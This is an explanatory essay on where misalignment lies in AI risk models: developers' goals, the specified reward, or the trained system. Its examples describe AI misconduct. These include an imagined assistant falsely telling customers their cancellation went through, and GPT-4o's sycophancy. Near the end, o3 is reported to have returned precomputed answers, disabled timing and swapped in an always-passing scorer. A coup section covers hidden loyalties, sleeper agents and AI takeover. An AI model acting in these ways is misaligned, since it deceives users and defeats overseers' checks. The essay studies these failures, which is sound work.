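# Where misalignment sits in AI risk models: the developer's goals, the specified goal, or the trained system

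## The three places where a goal can go wrong

An AI system is misaligned when it pursues something other than what people wanted from it. A risk model describes how an AI system, once built, leads to catastrophe. Many published risk models depend on misalignment, but they differ in where the fault lies. In some, the developers themselves want something bad. In others, the developers mean well, but the goal they give the machine fails to say what they meant. In a third group, the stated goal is fine, but the machine learns a different one. A 2023 post, *Cheat sheet of AI X-risk*, labelled risk models by roughly these three locations. The scheme assumes a particular account of how a goal gets from people into a machine.

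### From a wish to a trained model

Suppose a subscription service wants an AI assistant to answer its customers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment for policymakers by more than 100 independent experts, describes the usual method, deep learning, in which a network of simple connected units learns the task from data. Nobody at the company writes the assistant's replies or the rules for producing them. Each connection in the network has a strength, called a weight, and training adjusts the weights when the network makes mistakes. The trained network is called a model. When a model chooses actions, such as sending a reply to a customer, researchers call its rule for choosing an action in each situation a policy.

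Adjusting the weights requires a score. Rudner and Toner (2021), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, describe an objective function as an expression whose value is high when the model does badly and low when it does well, so training adjusts the weights gradually to lower it. In reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for some outputs and penalises it for others, the score comes from a reward function, and training raises it. Sometimes the developer can write the reward function as a formula. When that isn't possible, people judge the outputs and the developer trains a system to predict their judgments. Rudner and Toner mention a simulated robot that learned to do a backflip this way, with people comparing two videos of it at a time, hundreds of times, and picking the one that looked more like a backflip.

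The training data are the examples and situations that shape the weights. Deployment is the use of the finished system, here with paying customers. A company that deploys a support assistant often builds it on another company's general-purpose model, an arrangement the *International AI Safety Report 2026* also describes. "The developer" may therefore be two firms with different goals. Below, "the developer" means the subscription service, because it decides what the assistant is for.

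Training data cover only some of the situations a system will meet. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes how two settings of a network's weights can both score well in training yet behave differently in situations that come up later. If their scores are equal, the training score gives no reason to prefer either. Which one training produces depends partly on luck, such as the random numbers used as starting weights, and partly on inductive bias, the tendency of a training method to find some solutions rather than others that fit the data equally well. Developers influence inductive bias when they choose a network design and a training method, but they do not specify it explicitly, as they do a reward.

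### Risk models and development models

Many authors say "threat model" where others say "risk model", but it is useful to separate the two. *Threat models*, a short entry on the online forum LessWrong, explains a threat model as a story of how a particular risk plays out. It then borrows a distinction from *The Importance of Threat Models for AI Alignment*, in which the DeepMind researcher Rohin Shah divides a threat model into two parts. The development model describes how people come to build AGI, by which Shah means a powerful AI system, and the risk model describes how that system leads to existential catastrophe.

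Shah argues for having both a development model and a risk model by showing what is missing without one of them. One old risk model concerns a "utility maximizer", a system that picks whichever plan scores highest on some fixed measure and therefore seeks power, resources and its own survival. This suggests building systems that optimise only mildly, or having them learn the right measure from human behaviour. But it comes with no development model, so nobody can say how likely such a system is. Shah also found two development models plausible, one in which AGI grows out of language models and one in which it grows out of reinforcement learning with large networks. Neither comes with a risk model, so there is nothing yet to fix. Shah's own proposal includes both kinds of model. Networks trained on diverse tasks develop general skills. Then the world changes, for instance because of a pandemic,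 and the system adapts and keeps its large influence but no longer does what people want. Shah adds that the two models must concern the same kind of AGI, or a remedy for one will not apply to the other.

*Clarifying AI X-risk*, a later post from DeepMind's AGI safety team, presents the team's own threat model in this form. In its development model, developers scale up present methods, fine-tune on human feedback, and make few further fundamental innovations. Its risk model begins with the source of misalignment.

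A risk model identifies where a goal goes wrong, but the possible locations depend on the development model. The third location, the trained system, exists because developers train their systems. A program that people write line by line can contain bugs, but it has no training process between the stated goal and the product, so inductive bias cannot affect it.

### Wishes, blueprint and behaviour

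In a 2018 post titled "Building safe artificial intelligence", Pedro Ortega, Vishal Maini and colleagues at DeepMind named the successive forms that a goal takes. The ideal specification is what the designers have in mind, the design specification is what they put into the system, and the revealed specification is what the system does. Rudner and Toner explain the terms with a robot that has to move a mug. The ideal specification is that the robot moves the mug from one place to another within a certain time without breaking it or anything else. The design specification might be an expression that rewards the robot for keeping its distance from other objects and deducts points for slowness or for putting the mug in the wrong spot. That expression has no penalty for breaking the mug, so a robot that slammed it down in the right place, on time, would lose no points even if it broke.

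Shah and colleagues call the three forms of the goal wishes, blueprint and behaviour, and they name the two gaps between them. A mismatch between wishes and blueprint is outer misalignment. The feedback is wrong, which leads to specification gaming, where the system scores well on the specified goal without doing what the developer wanted. A mismatch between blueprint and behaviour is inner misalignment. The feedback is right but fits several goals, and the typical result is goal misgeneralization, where the system's behaviour looks right in training but it competently pursues an unintended goal in new situations. Researchers dispute how to draw the line between the two in hard cases.

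All three terms are harder to define than they sound, beginning with the developer's wishes. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) defines those wishes precisely in toy environments, where an agent moves around a small grid and collects reward. Each environment also has a performance function, hidden from the agent, that measures whether it behaves safely and as intended. If reward and performance differ, the environment poses a specification problem; if they agree and the agent still does badly, it poses a robustness problem. The method works because the researchers wrote the wishes down as a second formula, but a company that had such a formula for its support assistant would train on it.

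What people want can also change. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (2026) describes the same chain in software that AI agents write, and notes that people often discover what they want only by using the product. Their stated requirements capture only part of what they want at one moment, and a gap between intent and requirements can come from omission, ambiguity, conflict or a change of mind. The paper adds a gap that the 2018 scheme does not single out, between the developers' picture of the environment and the real world. Its definition of reward hacking covers optimisation that benefits from either gap. So a system can exploit a mistaken assumption about where it would run, even if the stated goal has no fault.

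Usage of "specification" also varies. *Alignment of Language Agents* (Kenton, Everitt and colleagues, 2021) includes the training environment and the training algorithm in the design specification, along with the reward function. On that reading, a poor choice of training situations is a misspecification even if every reward was correct, so much of the second gap falls under the first. A narrower usage keeps the two gaps separate by limiting the specified goal to the objective used to build the system, whether that is a reward function, graders' judgments or written rules that developers use in training. The published "constitutions" and model specifications of some AI companies count as part of the specified goal to the extent that they shape training.

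Describing a trained system's behaviour in terms of a "goal" need not imply that the system wants anything. Shah and colleagues count behaviour as consistent with a goal if one can view it as performing the corresponding task well, whether or not the system represents the goal internally, so a system can have different goals in different settings. The *Singapore Consensus 2026*, a survey of research priorities from Singapore's AI safety institute, notes that scientists still largely don't understand what coherent goals, if any, today's leading systems have, and that most alignment research therefore concerns behaviour in practice.

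### The gap above the wishes

The 2018 scheme measures everything else against what the designers want. It identifies two gaps but does not assess the designers' own goals. Rudner and Toner acknowledge that a system with a well-specified objective can still do harm, because its designer may be malicious or indifferent. They consider a close match between wishes and behaviour necessary but not sufficient for trustworthy AI.

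A third gap can lie between the developer's goals and an outside standard used to judge them. Choosing that standard is a question about values, and Kenton and colleagues show how open it is. The target of alignment might be one person, a company, a country or all of humanity. After deciding whose wants count, one still has to choose between options such as their instructions, their actual preferences, the preferences they would have if better informed, and their well-being. The philosopher Iason Gabriel, whose discussion Kenton and colleagues follow, leaned towards society's values. Depending on the choice, the same assistant can be aligned with the company that runs it and misaligned with the customers who use it.

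Some frameworks treat the third gap as part of the first. Singapore AISI separates three engineering tasks: specifying the behaviour one wants, validating that the specification meets the needs of "the user, developer, or society", and verifying that the system meets the specification. Verification corresponds to the gap between the specification and the system's behaviour. But validation covers two different checks, because a specification may capture exactly what the developer wanted and still serve society badly.

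Other frameworks leave out the third gap. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), which sets out Google DeepMind's approach, defines misalignment as the AI system knowingly causing harm against the developer's intent, and misuse as a user instructing the system to cause harm against the developer's intent. An assistant that faithfully carries out its developer's harmful plan is therefore neither misalignment nor misuse under these definitions, though the paper does not claim that its risk areas are exhaustive.

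### One complaint, three faults

A customer of the subscription service writes to the assistant and asks to cancel. The assistant replies warmly that everything is taken care of, and the chat ends. Next month the company charges the customer's card again.

Perhaps the company's managers saw how much money it lost through cancellations and asked for an assistant that would stop customers from leaving. The developers rewarded the model for every customer who was still paying a month later, and it learned to stall and reassure people who wanted to cancel. The company's wishes, the specified goal and the model's behaviour all agree. The fault lies in the developer's goals, and people will notice it only if they ask whether a company should treat its customers like that.

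Or the fault may lie in the specified goal. In that case, the company really wanted its customers' problems solved but had no easy way to measure that, so it rewarded closed tickets. Falsely assuring a customer that a cancellation has gone through closes a ticket just as well as actually cancelling, and takes less work. Kenton and colleagues quote an old phrase from the study of organisations for this mistake, "rewarding A, while hoping for B".

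In the third version, the fault lies in the trained system and is harder to see. The company rewarded solved problems, and during training its staff checked every conversation against the account records, so no false reassurance earned a point. But the practice customers asked only for things the assistant could do, and they were pleased exactly when it did them. The goals "solve the problem" and "please whoever is typing" would therefore have earned the same reward in every training conversation, and inductive bias led the assistant to learn the second. After launch, people ask to cancel subscriptions they bought through an app store. The assistant can't cancel these, but it tells people what they would like to hear.

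A real assistant may well combine these faults. Singapore AISI give the example of a chatbot that learns to pander to users' opinions. This behaviour looks just like the third version, but it comes from the second location, because training rewarded whatever users approved of. Risk models replace the assistant with a far more capable system, whose faults could lead to a catastrophe rather than a wrong bill. Such a system might, for example, seek power, meaning resources or influence that would help with almost any goal.

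### Why the location might matter

The customer cannot tell the three versions apart, but they need different fixes. If the company was rewarding closed tickets, it should change the reward to give points only when the account records show a cancellation. In the third version, that check was already in place, but training on conversations in which the pleasing answer and the true one differ could help. Shah and colleagues recommend more varied training data for this kind of failure, but note that someone has to foresee which variety will matter. They also suggest examining the network's internal computation to select models that give good answers for good reasons.

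Some remedies work for either fault. In DeepMind's 2025 plan, Shah and colleagues try to train an aligned model, but they also add monitoring and restricted access, which should limit the damage if training fails for any reason. A monitor that compared the assistant's promises with the billing records would catch the false reassurance in both cases. It would not help in the first version, because the company running the monitor is content with what it sees.

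The same paper groups risks by the kind of remedy they need, so it separates bad human actors from bad AI systems. Richard Ngo, in the talk *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, suggested as a provocation that researchers drop the distinction between humans using AI to do bad things and AI deciding to do them, arguing that it is not useful. The support assistant example gives some reason to keep it. If managers want customers trapped, a more accurate reward function and better training data will trap them more effectively, and the pressure to stop has to come from a regulator, a court, or staff who refuse. Technical work still helps, because methods for aligning models to arbitrary targets also give governments something to regulate with, as the DeepMind plan points out. For example, a regulator can order the company to field an assistant that honours cancellations only if the company knows how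 to train one.

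## When the developer's goals are the problem

In some risk models, the fault lies in the developer's goals. The system does what its developers want, or comes close enough that its remaining errors don't cause the harm, and what they want is bad. The subscription company fits this model because its managers wanted an assistant that trapped customers and got one. A simple check is to imagine that the developers had a perfect reward function and perfect training. If the harm would still happen, or would happen faster, the problem is their goals.

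The forum post *A misalignment taxonomy* draws the line in the same place. It counts a failure as technical if the failure can occur even when we fully endorse the goal the developers have in mind, and it uses "human misalignment" for the ways that goal could itself be wrong. Some people treat human misalignment as a kind of outer misalignment, but the post favors keeping the developer's intended goal as a separate step between the objective function and the "correct" goal. The separation is useful in practice because developers with different goals can write the same reward function. Suppose two companies reward their assistants for keeping customers, one because it wants to keep them whether or not they are satisfied, and the other because it has no better measure of satisfaction. Only the second would be glad to learn that its assistant was keeping customers without satisfying them.

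### Aligned with whom

*Aligned with Whom* (Korinek and Balwit, 2022) distinguishes direct alignment from social alignment. A system is directly aligned if it pursues goals consistent with those of its operator, regardless of how it affects anyone else. It is socially aligned if its goals are consistent with the broader goals of society, taking into account everyone it affects. The "operator" is whoever creates, runs and controls the system, though the paper notes that these may be different parties.

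They illustrate the difference between direct and social alignment with two developers. Ted builds a program to screen résumés and leaves out applicants' race to avoid racial bias. The program still picks up race from names, addresses and schools, and makes the biased decisions Ted wanted to avoid, so direct alignment fails. Mark builds a recommendation system to keep people engaged on a social network, learns that it is sharply increasing political polarisation, and leaves it running. The system does what Mark wants but harms society, which is a failure of social alignment.

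Mark appears again later in the paper, with the same system and the same polarisation, but this time he is dismayed. Korinek and Balwit now treat the case as a failure of direct alignment, caused by too narrow a goal. The code, training data and logs could be identical in both versions, in which case an engineer would have to ask Mark to tell them apart.

The harm in Mark's case is an externality, an effect on people who neither agreed to it nor are compensated for it. But an externality alone doesn't make a goal bad. When one company improves its AI system and takes a rival's customers, the rival suffers a large externality, but most societies allow this because consumers benefit. So calling a developer's goal bad requires a standard from outside the developer for deciding which harms count.

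### Choosing a standard

The law is an obvious standard for judging a developer's goals, because it is written down and courts enforce it. It already binds the people who operate AI systems; a civilian may not program a robot to kill someone, for example. But the law can lag behind the technology. Korinek and Balwit give the example of surveillance, which once took so much labour that governments reserved it for a few important targets, so a law against mass surveillance would have been redundant. AI then greatly reduced the labour needed, and a developer could build tools for mass surveillance before any legislature had reason to object. The law is also a poor standard for judging people who are powerful enough to change it.

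One could instead ask what serves the public's interests. Welfare economists do this with a social welfare function, which scores each option by how good it is for society. Different functions can rank the same options differently. Suppose one plan leaves three people with 10, 10 and 1 units of well-being, and another leaves each of them with 5. A utilitarian function adds up the units and ranks the unequal plan higher, by 21 to 15. A Rawlsian function counts only the worst-off person's units and ranks the equal plan higher, by 5 to 1. Whether a developer working towards the unequal plan is serving the public therefore depends on the function.

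A correct morality would settle such questions if people could agree on what it requires. *A misalignment taxonomy* mentions that a moral realist, who holds that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks, would worry that developers might instil the wrong objective. But a developer who feels sure of the right answer may be dangerous because of that certainty. Korinek and Balwit imagine a perfect altruist who builds an AI to carry out society's preferences. The altruist becomes a dictator if their reading of those preferences is wrong or if society changes its mind.

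This is an argument for a democratic procedure, but voting has a flaw that Condorcet described in 1785. Suppose one voter ranks three options A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three voters prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so the majority's preferences form a cycle. Kenneth Arrow later proved that, under a few conditions that seem reasonable, the only way to combine individual rankings that always produces a consistent group ranking is to let one person decide everything. Someone also has to choose who votes. Korinek and Balwit distinguish alignment with a group, with a country and with the world, and expect agreement to shrink as the group grows.

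Korinek and Balwit respond with a weaker standard. They call a system socially aligned if its choices never contradict the rankings on which society generally agrees. People may agree that A is better than both B and C, for example, without agreeing on how B compares with C. Human rights work in a similar way, protecting a few things firmly and leaving the rest open. This weaker standard covers much of what matters in risk models about catastrophe, since almost everyone agrees that human extinction is worth avoiding. A developer willing to cause it would fail any of the standards above. The choice of standard matters more when many decent people share the developer's goal.

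### Two meanings of "intent"

Some tables of risk models label the column for this location "intent", meaning the developers' intent. The word's better-known use in the field refers to the AI's intent. Paul Christiano (2018), in *Clarifying “AI Alignment”*, calls an AI aligned with an operator, H, if it "is trying to do what H wants it to do", a property he has since called "intent alignment".

The definition covers the AI's motives, not its knowledge or ability. Suppose an AI goes to buy apples because it believes its operator likes them, but the operator prefers oranges. Christiano counts this AI as aligned because it was trying to do what the operator wanted. An aligned AI can also make moral mistakes. Christiano separates getting an AI to try to do the right thing from working out what the right thing is, and he thinks many of the problems that a broader definition would include are much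 less urgent.

The definition doesn't restrict who H is. Korinek and Balwit point out that H may want something that seriously harms other people. An intent-aligned AI can therefore belong in the "intent" column, and it may be especially dangerous there because it is trying to help H. This is easy to overlook. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Christiano explained the term as an AI trying to do what "you" want, then described the stereotypical failure as an AI working at cross purposes to humanity. The two descriptions are roughly equivalent when the operator is decent.

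### AI-enabled coups, premise by premise

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-enabled coups*, describe a risk model in which a small group, or even one person, uses advanced AI to seize control of a country. They worry most about heads of state, military officials and the leaders of frontier AI projects, and think a coup could happen even in an established democracy. Their argument depends on several premises, some better supported than others.

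The argument assumes AI systems that surpass the best human experts in the skills that matter for seizing power, such as developing weapons, planning strategy and breaking into computers. It also assumes that seizing power is hard today because even dictators need soldiers, civil servants and workers, any of whom can refuse to cooperate. If AI can do their jobs, strikes and civil disobedience become much less effective, and a new ruler can replace even loyal supporters. Dictators' dependence on other people is hard to dispute, but it is less certain how far armies and governments will hand their work to machines. Davidson and colleagues expect militaries to be cautious, though they think competition could push them to adopt autonomous systems too fast.

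A plotter who replaces people with AI systems also needs those systems to be loyal to the plotter, because AI soldiers that put the constitution first would be as much of an obstacle as human ones. A head of state could arrange this openly by insisting that military AI give priority to the head of state's commands, whatever the law says. A chief executive could do it secretly by directing an obedient AI workforce to build a hidden loyalty into the next generation of systems. Each generation would then build it into the next, until such systems ran the army's weapons. As evidence, Davidson and colleagues cite "sleeper agents", demonstrations of AI systems that hide their true goals until they can act on them. These demonstrations make a hidden loyalty credible, but they don't settle whether one would survive several generations of new models and testing by people looking for it. Davidson and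 colleagues think detection could be very difficult, especially if the project's technology is well ahead of the testers'.

The plotters also need AI capabilities that their opponents lack, or the opponents could respond with AI of their own. Davidson and colleagues expect fewer people to have access to such capabilities as development costs rise and governments centralise development, and they think a project whose AI can do AI research could pull far ahead of its rivals. This premise would be weaker if several developers had similar capabilities. The plotters may not need much force, though. Past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening.

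Finally, someone in a position to seize power has to want it. This premise is easier to satisfy than it seems, because the desire can come late. Davidson and colleagues suggest that leaders might consider a coup only once they see a clear opportunity. In the short story that closes their summary, a fictional Dr Nathan Reeves heads a US government project to build superintelligence and comes to fear that Pentagon officials will weaponise his technology. To prevent misuse, he accepts his AI adviser's proposal to make all future systems secretly loyal to him. Later, when the president tries to escalate a conflict with a foreign power, Reeves has combat robots surround the White House and declares himself head of state.

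Reeves's systems do exactly what he wants. But the government that launched the project wanted systems loyal to the state, and from its perspective someone had tampered with the specified goal. Where the fault lies depends on who counts as the developer. This is one reason LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, treats principals, the parties on whose behalf a system acts, as a separate axis of misalignment.

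The coup also depends on intent alignment working. Without it, Reeves's AIs could seize power and keep it for themselves. A commenter on the post observes that a coup leader would have to trust the AIs during the coup, because most humans would oppose the plan and so could not easily help to control them. Progress on intent alignment would remove this obstacle.

One remedy is to train systems that refuse to help with a coup. A commenter suggested that companies should never produce a "helpful-only" model, one without trained-in limits on whom or what it helps, even as an intermediate step. This would deliberately create a gap between the developer's wishes and the system's behaviour, which alignment researchers otherwise try to avoid. Another commenter objected that giving an AI its own values would be irreversible if those values turned out to be terrible, and that only intent-aligned systems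 remain adjustable by humans. Both fears are reasonable, and a system that could resist a bad leader might also resist a good one trying to fix it. Davidson and colleagues put more weight on safeguards around the system, such as audits for secret loyalties, transparency about capabilities, and security against insiders. They concede that a powerful leader could remove many of these safeguards on the way to seizing power, though not all of them without help.

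### Mistaken, indifferent and outwitted developers

A well-meaning developer can be wrong about the facts or about what is good. The dismayed Mark didn't foresee what his system would do to people's politics, a factual mistake that puts the fault in the specified goal. Now suppose a developer sincerely believes that only total consumption matters and builds a system to maximise it, and the poorest people end up worse off. Told of this, the developer replies that the system is working as intended. Here the fault lies in the developer's goals, however kind the motive. One test is how the developers would react if shown the outcome. If they would defend it, the fault is in their goals, and if they would be dismayed, it is probably in the specified goal or the trained system.

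This test is harder to apply if the developer would change their mind after a year's reflection. Christiano acknowledges that "what H wants" is an even more problematic phrase than "trying". For sorting risk models, it seems better to count what developers want when they build and run the system, because that determines whether they will accept a correction. If we instead counted what they would want after thinking it over, almost any moral mistake would become a failure to specify the goal correctly, and hardly anything except settled malice would count as a problem with the developer's goals.

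The indifferent Mark, who leaves his system running, doesn't want polarisation either, but he cares only about engagement. His goal still counts as bad because he wouldn't use a reward function that penalised polarisation, even if someone gave him one. The case is less clear when a developer never checks for harm. Korinek and Balwit note that operators may have little incentive to find out what harm their systems do, and suggest impact assessments like the environmental ones governments require before a highway is built. An assessment wouldn't make developers care about the harm, but they could no longer claim not to know about it. For developers who know the results and carry on, Korinek and Balwit discuss taxes on the harm and, in the worst cases, prohibition.

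A malicious user can give a good developer's system a bad goal after training, through an instruction. Google DeepMind's safety plan calls this misuse. Suppose a swindler gets a general-purpose assistant to write convincing letters to pensioners. If the developer wanted it to refuse, the assistant has departed from the developer's wishes, and the fault lies in the specified goal or the trained system as well as in the swindler. If the developer was content for it to do whatever paying customers asked, the developer is indifferent in the way Mark was. This difference is lost if the swindler counts as the "operator", because the assistant is then directly aligned regardless of what the developer wanted.

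### When a developer and a state disagree

Most onlookers would agree about whose goal was bad in those cases, but they disagree about the dispute between the US Department of War and Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Anthropic's terms for national security use prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In February 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth demanded a term allowing "all lawful uses", and Anthropic refused. In March, the department designated Anthropic a supply chain risk. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the department then cancelled its contracts with Anthropic, began removing Claude from its systems and barred contractors from using Anthropic as a subcontractor.

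On September 25, 2026, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation by two votes to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the opinion. The law covers the risk that any person may "manipulate" a product to deny its function, and the majority held that manipulation requires no bad motive. The judges saw no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", but the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic had said it has no remote kill switch, but the court answered that the company shapes Claude's behaviour through training in each new version. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" alongside neighbouring words such as "sabotage" to mean subversive and deceptive acts, which would exclude a contractor openly enforcing its terms.

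In August, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California had set aside a parallel designation under a different law and called the government's record "slim" in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic petitioned for a rehearing of the Washington case in October, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably grant one.

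The government places the fault in the developer's goals. Lawfare, a legal news site, reported from the California case that the government feared undisclosed guardrails that would enforce Anthropic's "private view of morality". If such guardrails existed and worked, Claude would be doing just what Anthropic wanted. Anthropic's position is that a model that served every lawful military use could serve some bad ones.

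None of the outside standards settles this. The appeals court decided whether the secretary had the power to exclude a supplier, not whether Anthropic's limits are good. A democratic standard gives the department a strong claim, since an elected government is responsible for defence. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, objects to a mission-critical supplier reserving control over lawful military uses. But the public also includes the Americans a surveillance system would watch. On Korinek and Balwit's definition, social alignment requires neither option, because society has not ranked them clearly enough.

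Both sides also appealed to the unreliability of the trained system. Anthropic wanted to keep Claude out of fully autonomous lethal weapons and mass surveillance because, according to *Anthropic vs. DoW preliminary injunction ruling*, it holds that Claude is not ready for safe use in either. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that Judge Gregory Katsas worried at the appeal hearing in May that "the model is still unpredictable", which he saw as a reason to let the department keep Claude out of its supply chain.

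### Misaligned coalitions

Under the appeals court's reading of the supply-chain law, it didn't matter whether Anthropic meant well. In *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, Richard Ngo recommends treating intent similarly in AI safety. He argues that as AIs become agents, misusing one will mostly mean telling it to do something by itself. After that, events look much the same as if the AI had decided to do it without being told.

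Ngo supports this with pairs of similar technical problems. Developers use much of the same machinery to monitor AIs for signs of misalignment and users for signs of misuse. A model that behaves well until it sees a chance to misbehave resembles one in which somebody has planted a backdoor, because in both cases certain inputs produce radically different behaviour. AIs passing hidden messages to each other pose roughly the same problem as jailbreaking, where a person finds an input that makes a model misbehave.

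Ngo thinks an actor's size and position matter more for governance than whether it is human. Researchers often discuss the risk that terrorists might use openly released AI to build bioweapons, which is a reason not to release it. States have built some of the worst bioweapons and will have AI regardless, so open release might help others defend against them. Similarly, a misaligned AI on a lone server poses a different problem from one running throughout a major military. Ngo therefore proposes the concept of a "misaligned coalition", a group of humans and AIs trying to grab power "in illegitimate ways". Ngo thinks it is usually unnecessary to know who is in charge of the coalition.

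*AI-enabled coups* describes AI takeover and AI-enabled coups as having similar threat models, and many of its safeguards work against both. In the discussion, one participant imagines a coup after which the AIs keep a human leader for the time being because it suits them in international politics. The leader believes that he is in charge, but the AIs are almost certain to come out on top. Whether that is a human takeover or an AI takeover seems to be partly a matter of definition, and people trying to stop the coup could leave the question for later.

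Anyone trying to prevent the coup would first need to know whether Reeves or the AIs hold the bad goal. Research that makes AI systems follow their project leader's instructions more reliably could remove the danger if the AIs hold it, but would help Reeves carry out his plan if he does. A funder who knew only that a misaligned coalition might form could not tell whether to pay for this research. An auditor who reports to the project's leader can catch a rogue AI, but needs to report to someone else if the leader is the one plotting. Arresting Reeves would remove the person giving the orders if the plan is his, but would leave the AIs' plan intact if he is only a figurehead.

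The new term still needs an outside standard, because someone has to decide which ways of gaining power are illegitimate. It also leaves out harms that don't involve a power grab, such as the polarisation in Mark's network.

Who holds the goal also affects how bad the outcome would be. One commenter on the coup post supposed that a human takeover would lose a tenth of the future's value and an AI takeover nearly all of it. If the chance of AI takeover were 30 per cent, and a human takeover would rule it out, the expected loss would be about 30 per cent without the coup and 10 per cent with it, so preventing the coup would do harm. Someone pointed out in reply that the two risks are connected. A coup leader has to give AIs enormous power with few people to check them, which gives misaligned AIs a good opportunity to seize power themselves. If the AIs hand the power back, alignment was probably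 going well, and AI takeover was unlikely to begin with. One of the report's authors has argued that a single person taking over the world might be worse than AI takeover, which would reverse the commenter's assumption.

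## When the specified goal is the problem

A developer with decent goals still has to turn them into something that training can score. Outer misalignment arises when that score rewards something other than what the developer values. Scores and values almost never match exactly, but the difference is often harmless, so it is useful to measure how much the developer loses by it.

### The cost of a wrong score

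Let R be what the developer values and R′ what training rewards. Each assigns a number to every policy the system could follow. Write π for the policy that does best on R, and π′ for the one that does best on R′. The loss from outer misalignment is then

R(π) − R(π′)

Both terms use R because the loss is measured in what the developer values. The loss is never negative, since no policy does better on R than π.

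Suppose 100 customers write to the subscription company in a day, and its assistant can follow only two policies. Under policy A, it works through each case, closes 60 tickets and solves all 60 problems. Under policy B, it reassures everybody, closes 100 tickets and solves 30 problems. The company values solved problems, so R(A) = 60 and R(B) = 30. But it rewards the assistant for closed tickets, so R′(A) = 60 and R′(B) = 100. Training on R′ selects B, which solves 30 fewer problems a day than A.

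The loss depends only on which policy scores highest. If policy B closed just 55 tickets, rewarding closures would select A and the loss would be zero, although the score would still count 25 problems B hadn't solved. A reward function can therefore be quite inaccurate and cause no loss, while an error about a single policy can cause a large loss if that policy gets the highest score.

The loss also depends on which policies the system can carry out. An older chatbot that could only read out help pages might not be able to reassure anyone convincingly. Without B, rewarding closed tickets would work well, and the company might keep the reward for years before a more fluent model made B possible. This matters for risk models about very capable systems because a good record with today's model doesn't show that the same reward function will be safe with the next one.

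The formula describes a system that has learned the best policy for R′. Real training often stops short of that, which can benefit the developer. If two policies are both optimal for R′, the formula gives no single answer, and a bad outcome counts as a fault in the trained system.

### A boat going in circles

The best-known example of specification gaming is an agent that learned to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners, described in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). Most people who play try to finish the race quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the course rather than for progress around it. The researchers assumed that the score would reflect the aim of finishing the race. Instead, the agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly knock over the same three targets, timing each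 lap to hit them just as they reappeared. Despite catching fire, crashing into other boats and going the wrong way, it scored on average 20 per cent more than human players.

Here R is finishing the race and R′ is the game's score. DeepMind (2020) explains the failure through reward shaping, which is giving an agent some reward along the way so that it learns faster. Shaping can change which policy is best unless the extra rewards are "potential-based", meaning they depend only on the change in some measure of where the agent is. If the boat gained points for moving forward along the course and lost the same number for moving back, a full circle would earn nothing. In the actual game, the targets reappear, so the boat gains points from them each time it circles.

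In 2016, OpenAI suggested several remedies. Two of them, having the agent imitate human demonstrations and having people judge its behaviour, have since become routine in training language models. The company thought a very small amount of human feedback might have kept the boat from going in circles. That is plausible for the boat, since anyone watching can see that it isn't racing. But human approval is also only a measure of what the developer wants, and a system can score well on it for the wrong reasons.

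### When users like the wrong answer

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and the model became noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), besides flattering people, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. The company began withdrawing the update three days later.

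OpenAI trains such models with several reward signals at once. Some measure whether an answer is correct or safe, others measure whether users like it, and the result depends on how much weight each signal gets. Suppose an honest answer earns 8 points for quality and 5 for user approval, while a flattering one earns 5 for quality and 9 for approval. If quality has 70 per cent of the weight, the honest answer scores higher, at 7.1 to 6.2. If the two weights are equal, the flattering answer scores higher, at 7 to 6.5.

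According to OpenAI, something like this happened to GPT-4o. The update added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Combined with other changes, this weakened the primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI calls this an early assessment and reports no experiment that removed one change at a time, so it is uncertain how much the new reward contributed. The company's first explanation, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), was simply that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

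The tests before launch failed for a related reason. OpenAI gave the new model to a small number of users and looked at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their preferences between answers and their patterns of use. The users seemed to like it, but a test that measures approval is a poor way to find out whether approval is the wrong thing to reward. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, and OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy that might have confirmed their impression. It launched the model because users liked it, and later said that this was the wrong call. OpenAI's dismay suggests that the fault was in the specified goal and not in what the company wanted, though a business also gains when people enjoy its product.

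### Cheating on programming tasks

Automated graders avoid the problem of flattered users. They can run a program that a model has written and check the output. But a model that can write programs can also interfere with the grader. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, describes how OpenAI's o3 model behaved on programming and AI research tasks that METR gave it. One task called for a fast program to run on a graphics chip. o3's code found the correct answer, which the scorer had already computed, and returned it. The code also disabled a function that the scorer needed to time the work. In another task, o3 replaced the scorer with a version that always reported success.

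METR calls all such cheating reward hacking, and found it in 0.7 per cent of o3's runs on HCAST, a broad collection of software tasks. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, it was more than 43 times as common, or about 30 per cent of runs, and on one task o3 eventually cheated in every run. METR suggests that seeing the entire scoring function on RE-Bench may have made cheating easier and made o3 more likely to consider it, though those tasks may also have been harder. The figures come from an earlier version of o3 and may be too low. When METR compared its two methods of finding suspicious runs on an older Claude model, the methods together found five real cases, but neither found all five.

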